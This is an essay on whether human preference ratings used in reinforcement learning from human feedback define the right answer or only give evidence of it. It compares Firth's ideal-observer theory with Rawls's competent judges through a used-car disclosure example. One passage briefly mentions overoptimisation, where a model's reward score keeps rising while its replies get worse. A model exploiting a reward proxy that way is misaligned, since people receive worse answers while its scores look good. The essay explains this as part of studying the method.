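# Do human ratings define the right answer or only give evidence of it? Ideal-judge theories and reward modelling

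## Ratings, reward models and two ways to justify them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's opinions of its output. A person reads two replies to the same question and marks the better one. Developers gather thousands of these choices and adjust the system until it tends to write the sort of reply people chose. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in 2022, made the method famous, and Anthropic has trained its chatbot Claude in a similar way.

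The raters may be paid contractors, experts or ordinary users. They get tired and disagree with one another, and some of the questions they judge are moral ones. This raises the question of why a system's behaviour should follow their choices, and moral philosophers had already worked on a similar question. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer, an imagined judge who knows all the non-ethical facts and has no bias, would approve of it. A year earlier John Rawls had treated the careful verdicts of competent judges, who are real and fallible people, as evidence from which to work out moral principles.

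### From a choice to a training signal

RLHF in its present form grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks where success is hard to define by a rule. A good backflip is hard to define as a formula over joint positions, but anyone can recognise one. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors could also say that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

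Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. The result was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same request. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. From these comparisons the researchers fitted a reward model, which is a language model that they altered so that it puts out a single number, the score, for any request and reply.
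3. The language model wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changed the language model's parameters so as to make high-scoring replies more likely.

A recorded verdict of this kind is a rating, and the person who gives it is a rater. The final step used no human ratings. It ran on about 31,000 requests, with the reward model in place of the raters. The procedure worked by the raters' own standard, since they preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

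RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it alongside newer training that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics. He adds that many teams use judgments from other AI models in place of human ones, and that outsiders do not know the balance between the two in the latest systems. Developers who do use human ratings still fit reward models to them in much the same way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model fitted to human choices between pairs of replies. The developers treat its score as a proxy for "quality" (their quotation marks).

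### A car, two replies and a formula

Suppose a man is about to sell his car to a friend. The car has a defect that the friend has not noticed, and the man asks a chatbot whether he may hide the defect. Reply A warmly says yes. Reply B says he should disclose it. Ten raters compare the replies, and seven prefer A.

To turn votes like these into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the same year as Firth's paper. With r_A and r_B as the scores of the two replies, it reads:

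P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

P is the probability that a rater picks A, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and P is one half. As r_A increases relative to the other score, P approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Under the formula, the odds of a vote for A, P/(1 − P), equal exp(r_A − r_B), so the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. The car-sale votes split seven to three, which gives odds of about 2.33, so a reward model that fits them exactly will score A about 0.85 above B. A 90% majority would give a gap of about 2.2, and a 99% majority a gap of about 4.6.

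Developers fit the reward model by minimising a total penalty. The penalty for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model currently gives to that choice, so an unlikely choice adds a lot and an expected one adds little. For the ten car-sale votes, the total is −7 ln P − 3 ln(1 − P), which is smallest when P is 0.7. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to score differences. In practice, ten people seldom vote on the same pair. Ouyang and colleagues paid for only one contractor's label on most of their comparisons, to keep costs down, so a reward model has to learn a figure like 70% from single votes on many similar pairs.

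Only the difference between two scores is informative. Scores of 0.85 and 0 predict the same votes as scores of 100.85 and 100, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, which they set so that their contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. A high score therefore doesn't show that a reply is good. Lambert makes a related point about the votes, which is that the reply raters chose is often incorrect, because they only preferred it to the others on the screen and all of the replies may have been wrong.

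### What the seven votes show

The target of a set of ratings is whatever the ratings are supposed to be about. Sometimes it is easy to say how raters' votes bear on the target. Lambert compares the question of who is president of the United States with a choice between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he had asked two chatbots to write. The question about the president has a right answer, and no number of raters' votes will change it. With the poems, it is hard to say what a mistaken preference would be. The man's question about his car does not clearly fit either case.

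On the definitional reading, the right answer is whatever a suitable judge would approve. If the raters are suitable judges, their approval makes A the right reply, and there is no further fact they could have missed. Anyone who objects to the result has to argue that these raters were not suitable judges, or that the approval of ten raters does not show what such judges would approve.

On the evidential reading, a rater's verdict is fallible evidence of the right answer, or of the principles it follows from. Seven votes for A are some reason to think the man is permitted to stay silent, just as seven witnesses are some reason to believe a story. But all seven raters could be wrong, perhaps because a warm reply is more pleasant to read than a reproachful one.

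Many criticisms of the vote apply on both readings. Suppose that half the raters had skimmed the question and missed the word "defect". A defender of the definitional reading would discount their votes because they were unsuitable judges, and a defender of the evidential reading would discount them because they were bad witnesses. The small number of raters is also a problem on both readings: if people in general split evenly between A and B, seven or more out of ten raters would still pick A about one time in six. The readings differ when every rater meets whatever standard the theory sets for a good judge and all of them choose A. On the definitional reading, A is then the right answer, whereas on the evidential reading A is very probably right, but it still makes sense to ask whether the judges were wrong.

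Researchers mix the two ways of speaking, treating ratings sometimes as the definition of the right answer and sometimes as evidence of it. Christiano and colleagues write that they use human feedback "to define the task". A few pages later, they build into their model the assumption that raters have a constant probability of making an error, which implies that there is a right answer for raters to miss. They were training robots and had no reason to settle the point. *Justice After Identity* (2026), an essay on language models and theories of justice, openly treats human preferences as evidence of how AI systems ought to behave, but not as the "final standard".

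Both readings also assume that a click records a judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that it always does. People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and they make up preferences on the spot from cues in the wording. When the team removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A click that reflects no opinion could neither define the right answer to the man's question nor give evidence of it.

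### Why the formula fits both readings

The Bradley–Terry formula is compatible with both readings, because it describes how often people choose one thing over another, not whether they choose well. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a family of models that researchers first used to describe how people tell sensory stimuli apart and how they choose transport in a city. Someone who judges which of two weights is heavier can check the answer on a scale. The same equation covers a commuter who prefers the bus to the train, though she has no comparable way to find out that she was wrong. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one will beat the other.

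One derivation of the formula shows its neutrality more clearly. Zeng and colleagues start from a fixed score for each option, add a random amount to each, and assume that the chooser takes whichever total is larger. If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula follows exactly. The derivation does not specify what the random amounts represent. They could be mistakes by raters who have an imperfect grasp of the right answer, or they could be shifts and differences in taste where no right answer exists. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, identifies a further assumption that one underlying reward function governs everybody's feedback, which in effect averages the raters' preferences. That function, too, could represent a moral fact or the taste of an average rater.

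So at least three situations would produce the same gap of 0.85 in the car-sale case:

- B is the right reply, and A's warmth won seven raters over.
- A is the right reply, and three raters were too strict.
- There is no fact about which reply is right beyond what raters approve.

A thousand more votes of the same kind would fix the gap more precisely and leave all three possibilities standing.

Explicitly allowing for error changes little here. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however obvious the choice. Under that assumption, a 70% vote for A implies a gap of about 0.96, since some of the three votes for B were presumably noise. This counts only random clicks as errors. Correcting for them can widen A's lead but never put B in front, and it doesn't show whether the raters who answered in earnest were right.

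### Why training on the score calls for a licence

Training uses the score to make replies like A more probable for everyone who asks a similar question. This affects people who rated nothing, such as the friend who ends up with the car. If the score only described the raters, it would matter little whether ratings define the right answer or only give evidence of it. A survey firm could truthfully report that seven people in ten liked reply A, whatever the man owes his friend. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reward models as a target for optimisation "rather than an accurate representation of human values". Using the score as a target requires a licence, that is, a justification for treating ratings as a guide to how a system should behave.

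Some uses of ratings are easy to justify. A company that wants its customers to enjoy the replies can take ratings as a measure of enjoyment, and for goldfish poems that may be all anyone needs. But this gives neither the man nor his friend any reason to think that the advice about the man's car is sound. To justify using ratings for that sort of reply, we have to connect them with the right answer, and the definitional and evidential readings are two proposals for how to do so.

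Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since this was what the researchers "really care about". In the car-sale example, the same ten people comparing the same two replies could easily vote 7–3 for A under the training instruction and 7–3 for B under the evaluation instruction. Which vote should shape the system depends on what the developers want the ratings to be about, so they have to decide that before they fit a model.

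Training also extends the reward model's scores well beyond the comparisons that support them, because the language model writes replies unlike any that a rater saw. To limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the replies get worse by the standard of the target, Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Ouyang and colleagues showed that their method can fit a system to the preferences of one particular group. Their contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the researchers' own instructions had shaped the answers. They state that they do not claim that the researchers, the contractors or OpenAI's customers "are the right source of preferences".

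## What Firth and Rawls each claimed for a good judge's verdict

Ouyang and colleagues left open whose preferences a system should follow. Rawls and Firth each described in detail what a judge must be like for his moral verdicts to carry weight.

### Rawls's competent judge

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between people's competing interests, at least in some cases. For example, the man with the car has an interest in a good price, and his friend has an interest in a car that works. Rawls modelled his method on inductive logic, in which logicians look for reasonable rules for deciding how far to believe a theory, given the evidence. He looked for reasonable principles for deciding what to do, given the facts and the interests at stake. He set aside the separate question of whether such a method would persuade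 anyone.

Rawls started by describing the people whose judgments he wanted to collect. A competent judge must have normal intelligence but need not be brilliant, since Rawls assumed that ordinary people have moral insight too. The judge must know what an average intelligent person knows about the world and the consequences of common actions, as well as the particular facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, which for Rawls meant forming beliefs on evidence, looking for reasons for and against each course of action, keeping an open mind and trying to allow for one's own biases.

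The remaining trait is a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, which a judge can get from experience or, failing that, from imagination. He must not treat his own preferences as the measure of what other people's interests are worth. He must consider each interest as carefully as if it were his own before deciding what he thinks is just. In the car sale, a judge who has never depended on a car would have to imagine what a breakdown would mean for the friend, and one who has never been short of money would have to imagine what the money would mean for the seller.

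This description leaves out the judge's verdicts, as Rawls insisted it must. He later wanted to support a principle by pointing out that competent judges already seem to apply it without thinking about it. If "competent" meant "applies this principle", their agreement would be guaranteed and would not support the principle. Suppose a developer hired only raters who think the man must disclose the defect. They would all vote for reply B because of the hiring policy, so their votes would be no evidence that he must disclose it.

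Rawls defined good judges by traits that make a person more likely to find things out. Intelligence, information and an open mind help in any inquiry, and he thought a sympathetic imagination helps with questions of fairness in particular. He contrasted this with ideologies, which reserve knowledge of justice for one race, class or institution. He admitted that his tests are vague and would leave borderline cases. But he thought we already recognise the type, because these are the people we want as judges when our own interests are at stake.

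### Seven conditions on a judgment

Competent people can still judge badly when they are frightened or ill informed, so Rawls counted only some of their judgments. A considered judgment meets seven conditions:

1. The judge is safe from the consequences of the verdict. Nobody will punish him for it, for instance.
2. He does not stand to gain from it personally.
3. The conflict of interests is real, not hypothetical. Preferably it is also an ordinary and not especially difficult one, so that he has had a chance to think about similar problems.
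4. He has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair opportunity to state their side.
5. He feels certain that the verdict is correct.
6. The verdict is stable, meaning that competent judges have reached the same one in similar cases at other times and places.
7. He did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

Rawls ruled out fear and partiality because they distort judgment, and he required knowledge of the facts because a judge without it can reach a just decision only by luck. He also required the judge to feel certain, but he distinguished this feeling sharply from the logical relation between a claim and the evidence for it, so a judge can feel certain and still be mistaken. He required certainty only because we can learn little from verdicts that seem confused even to the people who give them.

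The seventh condition guards against the same circularity, since we can't fairly test a principle against judgments that people reached by applying it. Rawls still allowed the judge to reflect for a long time on the effects of different decisions, and even to rely on a common-sense rule, such as that people should keep their promises.

The seller's opinion about his car is not a considered judgment, since he stands to gain from it. Nor is the opinion of an outsider who has heard only the seller's story. The friend cannot state his side without learning about the defect, so judges who fully met the requirement to hear both sides could only consider the case after he knew about it.

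Rawls's stability condition handles disagreement differently from reward modelling. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a 7–3 split into a gap between two scores, so the disagreement helps determine the result. Rawls took serious disagreement as a reason to set a case aside. If a third of competent judges decided one way, a third the other way and the rest did not know, he would count none of their verdicts. He asked for stability only "by and large", so it is unclear whether he would count the verdicts in a 7–3 split among competent judges.

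### From judgments to principles

The next step is to look for principles that fit these judgments. Rawls called a set of principles an explication of some judgments if any competent person who applied the principles intelligently and consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdict in each case.

Suppose competent judges have considered three sales. They decided that a seller must tell the buyer about a defect the buyer has not noticed, that he need not point out a dent they are both looking at, and that he need not reveal what he originally paid. The principle "sellers must tell buyers everything they know" agrees with the judges only in the first case. "Sellers must disclose defects that the buyer has not noticed, but need not volunteer anything else" fits all three, so it is a satisfactory explication of these judgments. For Rawls, the only way to show that an explication is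 unsatisfactory is to find a considered judgment that it was meant to cover but that it contradicts or leaves undecided.

A considered judgment states only that, given these facts and these conflicting interests, one interest should come before the others. Like a rater's click, it contains no reasons. The principles provide the general reasons, so Rawls wanted them to be ones that an average competent person could understand in ordinary language. He also wanted as few as possible, since a separate principle for every case would gain nothing. A reward model also reproduces people's choices, at least roughly, but it would not qualify as an explication because its parameters are not principles that anyone could grasp and apply to the sale of a car.

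In explicating moral judgments, Rawls looked for principles that could have led to the same verdicts, whether or not anyone had those principles in mind. "An explication is not an analysis of the meaning of the ethical terms" in the judgments, he wrote, nor an account of what people intend to assert when they make them. It is also not a theory of what causes the judgments, so it made no difference for his purposes whether they came from a direct intuition of moral properties or from emotions produced by a person's upbringing.

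Rawls described explication, the search for principles that fit the considered judgments of competent judges, as a heuristic for finding reasonable principles. He presumed that if reasonable principles exist, the ones that fit these judgments will at least come close to them, but he did not claim that a good fit guarantees good principles. Nobody yet knew whether any set of principles would fit the whole range of such judgments.

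### How a principle can outweigh the evidence for it

Fit with considered judgments is only one of the four grounds Rawls gave for accepting a principle. He argued that personal quirks tend to cancel out when the judgments come from many people and many kinds of case. Principles that fit those judgments are more likely to capture whatever is constant in moral insight, if anything is, than principles one person thinks up alone. However, quirks cancel out only if they differ from judge to judge, so a prejudice that most of the judges share could end up in the principles.

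Another ground for accepting a principle is that competent judges freely come to accept it after discussing it openly and comparing it with their own judgments. A principle also gains support if it can settle current disagreements, or questions that arise later, in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable. Rawls's example was the long-standing moral problem of punishment. He compared this test to the way a scientific theory gains support by predicting facts that nobody knew when it was proposed.

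The remaining ground allows a principle to outweigh a group of considered judgments when judges notice the conflict and become convinced that the judgments were mistaken. Rawls observed that competent people often blame others for character traits that those people could not have changed even if they had chosen to. When someone points out a rule against such blame, they frequently withdraw it.

Suppose, in the car sale, that judges would require the seller to tell a friend about a defect but let him hide it from a stranger. This conflicts with the principle that sellers must disclose defects the buyer hasn't noticed. If the judges decided on reflection that they had been too easy on people who cheat strangers, the principle would pass the test. If they still thought friendship made the difference, the principle would need an exception. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to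 explain why a rejected judgment was mistaken, for example by finding a false belief or a narrow bias behind it.

This makes considered judgments fallible evidence. Rawls thought they were the most likely place to find people's developed sense of right and wrong, but he expected them to contain some "deviations, or confusions". His approach also offers a partial remedy for prejudices that averaging cannot remove. Judges can correct a prejudice if a principle conflicts with it and they can recognise the prejudice when they see the conflict. If they can't recognise it, all four tests might leave it in place.

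Verdicts also come late in justifying an action. A man defending telling his friend about the defect would first show that a principle supports doing so, and then that the principle passes the four tests. He would describe the judges only if someone pressed him further, and would then argue that nobody should prefer the verdicts of people who were ignorant of the facts or under emotional duress. Rawls did not expect to find principles that passed every test completely. He thought ethics, like other disciplines, would have to proceed piece by piece.

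### Firth's ideal observer

Firth analysed the meaning of ethical statements, which Rawls said he himself was not doing. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes the formula from Firth's 1952 article, *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. To apply an ethical term to something is to say that "any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way" under certain conditions. "Hiding the defect is wrong" would mean that any ideal observer would react to hiding it in a way such as disapproving of it.

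The analysis is dispositional because it concerns how an observer would react, whether or not one exists. Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, compares theories of this type to a familiar view of colour. On that view, a tomato is red if it would look red to normal people in normal light, so it stays red in a dark cupboard. Similarly, hiding the defect could be wrong even if no ideal observer ever hears about the sale.

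Firth's analysis is also absolutist, by which he meant that it does not essentially depend on terms such as "I", whose meaning varies with the speaker (Campbell 2018, *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*). If "hiding the defect is wrong" meant "I disapprove of hiding the defect", the seller could deny it, the friend could assert it, and both could be telling the truth about themselves. On Firth's analysis they contradict each other, because they are talking about the same hypothetical reactions. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on the grounds that it ties moral truth to a mind's reactions and still leaves room for real disagreement.

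In the formula, "any" ideal observer means every ideal observer. If some would approve of the man's silence and others would disapprove, it would be false both that all would approve and that all would disapprove. Ben-Moshe cites the philosopher Thomas Carson for the view that ideal observers might agree on some moral issues and not on others. If so, the theory would give objective answers to some moral questions but not all.

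Firth's observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts, "omnipercipient", disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and otherwise a normal human being. Firth drew these traits from ideas about what makes someone a good judge of moral questions. He could not also require the observer to reach the right verdicts, because the verdicts are supposed to determine what is right. Rawls left verdicts out of his definition of competence for a similar reason.

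Firth's ideal observer knows all the non-ethical facts, rather than only the relevant ones, because Firth thought that he could not use the notion of relevance to define the observer, according to a passage that Campbell quotes. On his theory, a fact is irrelevant to whether an act is right if an ideal observer would react to the act in the same way with or without knowing it. Defining the ideal observer as someone who knows the relevant facts would therefore be circular, since which facts are relevant depends on how an ideal observer would react.

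Omnipercipience is an unlimited power of imagination. Without it, an observer could know that a friend's car will break down on a motorway at night and still fail to appreciate what that would be like. Firth thought this power was very closely related to omniscience. Campbell treats omnipercipience as a way of gaining knowledge about other people's experiences, and denies that an ideal observer needs it in Firth's perfect form.

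The other traits remove familiar sources of bad judgment. A disinterested and dispassionate observer has no stake in the sale and no grudge against the seller. A consistent observer would not approve of the man's silence one day and disapprove of exactly the same silence the next. Richard Brandt, a moral philosopher who adopted a version of the approach himself, credited Firth's theory in 1955 with explaining why we value the advice of knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people. He thought it also explained why we reject some of our own earlier opinions once we think they came from self-interest, inconsistency or a lack of information (quoted in Kawall 2006, *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*).

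Firth considered adding love and compassion to the judge's traits but decided against it. He was not inclined to think that these virtues necessarily make someone a better judge, even if they make him a better person. They seemed to him valuable in a judge because of the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, which he had already included. Campbell disagrees and defends an observer who cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures. His theory is a form of utilitarianism, the view that only welfare ultimately matters.

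When a theory defines the right answer by a judge's reactions, changing the description of the judge can change that answer. If Firth's observer and Campbell's would react differently to the man's silence, the two theories differ about whether it is wrong. For Rawls, a different list of traits would change whose judgments he collected as evidence, but the same principle might still turn out to be the best one.

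Firth said that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". Kawall quotes Cynthia Stark's observation that Firth nowhere recommends trying to emulate the ideal observer when reasoning about particular situations. Firth's theory concerns what makes a moral claim true and includes no procedure for finding out which claims are true. Rawls supplied a procedure but gave no account of what moral claims mean.

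In the car sale, an ideal observer would know about the defect, what the repair will cost, whether the friend would have bought the car anyway and how much the seller needs the money. He would vividly imagine both men's situations and would not care which of them came out ahead. On Firth's theory, the silence is wrong if any such observer would disapprove of it, regardless of the seven votes for reply A. The ten raters are not ideal observers, so their votes could at most be evidence of how one would react. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can know how an ideal observer would react.

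### Brandt's objection, and a standard instead of a meaning

Brandt admired the theory but thought that Firth had given the observer more knowledge than he needed. In 1955 he proposed that the observer need only be vividly aware of the facts that would make a difference to his ethical reaction if he were disinterested, dispassionate and otherwise normal. To identify those facts, we would start with an observer who has no beliefs about the case and add true beliefs to see which change his reaction. Most facts would make no difference. The colour of the car, for instance, would presumably not affect his reaction to the seller's silence.

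Firth replied that whether a fact makes a difference depends on what else the observer knows. In his example, which Campbell retells, the observer knows that a man and woman are not married, but not that they are engaged. He then learns that the man has married someone else. Since he doesn't know the man made a promise, the fact that it was broken cannot affect his reaction, so under Brandt's test, facts about promise-keeping would wrongly count as irrelevant. Likewise, in the car sale, an observer who did not know about the defect would be unmoved to learn that the seller had kept quiet.

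Campbell thinks he can rescue Brandt's proposal by running the test from every possible starting point. He takes every set that can be made from the non-ethical facts, and every order in which those sets could come. For each order, he supposes that the observer believes everything and then loses beliefs step by step. A fact is relevant if removing it changes the observer's reaction in any of these runs. Even three facts would give eight sets, counting the empty one, and 40,320 orders. Because the test is part of a definition, it doesn't matter that no one could carry it out for a real case. If the test works, an ideal observer need only know the facts that bear on the case. For the car sale, these might be few enough for a well-informed person to know them all.

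In 1959, Brandt also changed the purpose of the theory. According to Ben-Moshe, he used the ideal observer mainly to provide a standard of correctness for moral judgments, and called this the "Qualified Attitude Method". Under this method, a moral judgment is correct if it agrees with the attitudes of someone who meets certain qualifications, whatever the person making the judgment has in mind.

This avoids a difficulty for Firth. Suppose the seller's mother tells him that hiding the defect is wrong. She may never have thought about omniscient observers, and may believe that wrong acts are the ones God forbids. If Firth's theory is correct, her words are still about how ideal observers would react, and a natural objection is that she didn't mean that. On the later version, she need not mean anything about observers, because the qualified attitudes only determine whether what she said is correct.

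A developer who takes ratings to define the right reply can likewise hold that it is whatever suitable judges would approve, without claiming that this is what people mean by "right". But the developer still has to defend the choice of judges, and needs a reason to think that their approval makes a reply right instead of merely indicating that it is.

Ben-Moshe follows Brandt in looking for a standard, but tries to keep the judge closer to real people. He draws on the impartial spectator of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. In Smith's account, people first learn to see themselves through the eyes of those around them. They then notice that these spectators are sometimes misinformed or have a personal stake, and imagine a better one. This judge is still hypothetical, and his approval settles what is right, but ordinary people can construct him by correcting faults they find in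 each other.

### What Rawls's judgments are evidence of

Rawls's paper is harder to classify than Firth's. Rawls treats considered judgments as evidence for principles, but different passages suggest different answers about what makes a principle sound.

Several passages in Rawls suggest that there are moral truths that judges can discover. He says that his conditions select the judgments "most likely to be correct", which implies that a judgment can be correct or incorrect. Near the end of his discussion of the four tests, he supposes that people have a capacity for knowing right and wrong, as they have for knowing what is true and false, and says that his method would then be a likely way of working out when they have that knowledge. On this interpretation, a considered judgment is evidence of what is right because it responds to what is right, as a thermometer reading responds to the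 temperature.

At the start of the paper, however, Rawls says that the objectivity of moral knowledge depends simply on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules and the decisions people make by them, not on "whether ideal value entities exist". If the four tests are such a method, then moral knowledge is objective whether or not moral facts exist independently of the method. A considered judgment would then be evidence of which principles reasonable people could accept.

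Rawls's indifference to what causes a judgment fits this second interpretation better. He would keep a considered judgment even if it came from an emotion that psychological and social forces had produced. That would be strange if the judgments mattered only as signs of independent moral facts, because whether a sign is reliable depends on what produces it. We would throw away a thermometer, for example, if its reading turned out to depend on the time of day and not on the temperature.

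Rawls tried to connect the two lines of thought by comparing ethics with science. He argued that the growth of science is evidence that people can tell true from false. Similarly, if someone found principles that fit competent judges' verdicts and passed the other tests, this would be evidence that people can tell right from wrong. So he did not need to assume from the start that the judges have this ability.

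A critic could reply that the comparison is uneven. A rule for forecasting the weather is tested against the weather, which does not depend on what forecasters think, whereas all four of Rawls's tests ultimately depend on the reactions of competent judges. If those judges shared a prejudice, some neat set of principles might fit their verdicts, win their free agreement and settle their disputes. This would be evidence that the judges are alike, but not that they know anything about right and wrong.

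Rawls had a partial answer. He held that people justify the rules of inductive reasoning in the same way as moral principles, by comparing them with judgments about evidence that they already trust. If someone insisted that a decision was still unjustified after passing every stage of his procedure, he would ask whether they were expecting too much. Perhaps they wanted to deduce the decision from some self-evident truth about the world, which he thought was logically impossible.

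This is a good defence of the claim that a decision can be justified, but justified beliefs can be false. If competent judges and well-tested principles all favour telling the friend about the defect, the man has as good a reason to tell him as anyone could give. The judges might still be wrong, however long they reflect, if they are tracking independent moral facts. If soundness is just a matter of passing the tests, they can be wrong only in the sense that more facts or further reflection would change their minds.

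Either way, Rawls's paper supports treating careful verdicts as evidence, since even on the more modest interpretation they are fallible evidence of sound principles. The paper does not rule out the view that such verdicts define the right answer. Defenders of that view have not ruled out the evidential one either. Ben-Moshe says that his main argument does not conclusively exclude the possibility that good judges' responses track independent moral facts, and that he is partly addressing people who already find the alternative appealing.

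In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described the goal as reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and considered judgments fit together after the person has revised each in light of the other. The 1951 paper had already allowed a principle to displace some judgments, but only as the last of its four tests. The book made revision in both directions central to the method.

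The book also criticises a kind of impartial spectator who, in Rawls's words, organises "the desires of all persons into one coherent system of desire" (quoted by Ben-Moshe from the 1999 edition). Such a spectator would treat the car sale like a decision within one life, where a person can reasonably accept a small loss for a larger gain. If the seller wanted the money badly enough, and the repair would be only a nuisance to the friend, the spectator might approve of the seller's silence, although the friend bears the loss and the seller gets the gain. Ben-Moshe answers that Smith's spectator keeps people separate, considering each person's interests from that person's own perspective and then comparing them without favouring either side.

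## Philosophical arguments about applying either reading to real raters

Firth defined right and wrong by the reactions of an ideal observer who need not exist, but developers collect reactions from real people. Anyone who uses his theory to justify using ratings has to connect those people's reactions to the observer's. One argument is that his definition gives real ratings no authority.

### The argument from the definition

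For the car sale, the argument runs as follows:

1. Hiding the defect is wrong if, and only if, any ideal observer would disapprove of it, and their disapproval is what makes it wrong.
2. So nobody else's reaction helps to make it wrong or permissible.
3. None of the ten raters is an ideal observer.
4. So the raters' votes do not help to make it wrong or permissible.
5. If the votes bear on the question at all, they do so as evidence of how an ideal observer would react.

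In ideal-observer theories, the observer's disapproval makes an act wrong. As Kawall points out, the observer doesn't simply detect a rightness that the act already has. If he did, ordinary people might detect it fairly well too, but the theory would then be a form of the evidential reading.

A developer might object that some raters are ideal observers. No rater could be Firth's observer, because nobody knows all the non-ethical facts. But Brandt and Campbell require less knowledge, and a calm, well-informed person with no stake in the car sale might qualify. Even if all ten raters do, they split seven to three, and Firth's formula gives no answer when qualified observers disagree. The theory does not depend on how many observers take each side, so the majority has no special standing, and the score gap of 0.85 that a reward model would derive from the votes corresponds to nothing in the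 theory.

A unanimous vote by ten qualified raters would be better, but it would still only be evidence. The definition concerns how any qualified person would react, so the developer would be inferring everyone else's reactions from a sample. If he has grounds for thinking that all qualified observers react alike, one rater would be enough, but he would still be gathering evidence, since he would need to establish that she was qualified.

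Ben-Moshe builds his judge from ordinary people's experience, but he still holds that the responses of a person, or a whole community, do not set the standard if they fail to meet the conditions for good judgment. He also distinguishes a society's own impartial spectator from a universal one. The society's spectator knows the facts and has no personal stake, but may share the society's prejudices. Slaveholders, for example, could weigh one another's interests fairly and never consider those of slaves. The universal spectator considers the interests of everyone the action affects. Ten careful contractors might still fall short of this standard if their instructions led them to think only about the customer who typed the question and not his friend.

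### Letting the raters define the answer

One way around the problem is to drop the idealisation and define the right reply as whichever one these raters prefer. Reply A is then right because seven of the ten chose it, and nobody has to speculate about what an omniscient judge would choose.

If ratings define the right answer, the raters cannot be wrong. Suppose seven of ten raters prefer reply A to reply B, and "A is the right reply" means that most of these ten people prefer A. Then the seven cannot have overlooked anything that would show A to be the wrong reply. The three who chose B weren't mistaken either, because they accurately reported their own preference. If the developer hires ten new raters the next day and seven of them choose B, then B is right by the new panel's ratings, but the new panel has not corrected the old one.

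If raters' preferences define the right answer, a rating can still be wrong when it fails to record the rater's preference, for example because her finger slips or the software swaps the two replies. We could interpret the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed in this way. But most of what people mean by rater error would no longer count as error. The rater who missed the word "defect" clicked on the reply she preferred, so on this view her vote is as good as any other.

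To discount that vote, the developer has to say that votes count only when the rater has read the question. This rule is sensible, but it already idealises the rater slightly, and it is hard to avoid adding more rules. The seller may have paid one rater twenty dollars to choose A, and another rater may be the friend's brother. Each exclusion moves the definition away from what the raters preferred and towards what they would have preferred under better conditions. A real vote can then once again differ from the verdict that defines the right answer.

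Philosophers who study well-being face the same choice. Subjectivists hold that what is good for a person depends on what she wants. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends this view and gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. He also supposes that he has no desire to try pineapple but would love it if he did. Because people can want what would be bad for them and not want what would be good for them, subjectivists have tended to rely on the desires a person would have if she were better informed.

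### Can raters predict an ideal observer?

If a developer keeps the ideal observer as the standard, ratings can still be evidence, provided that ordinary people can tell how such an observer would react. Some philosophers doubt that they can, and Kawall quotes and answers two of them. One, Linda Zagzebski, accepts that anyone might become impartial by an effort of will, but finds it much harder to imagine being omniscient and omnipercipient, and harder still to imagine how we would then respond.

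The other is Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in a paper on David Hume's ethics. An ideal observer would take account of every subtle and long-term effect that a person's character has on everyone. Ordinary people disagree about those effects, so they will disagree in the same way about how the observer would react, and the observer could not give them a common standard. Kawall points out that Sayre-McCord is describing a worry that shaped Hume's theory, not raising his own objection. The worry still applies to the car sale. If two raters disagree about whether the car is likely to break down on a motorway, asking how someone who knew the answer would feel won't help them.

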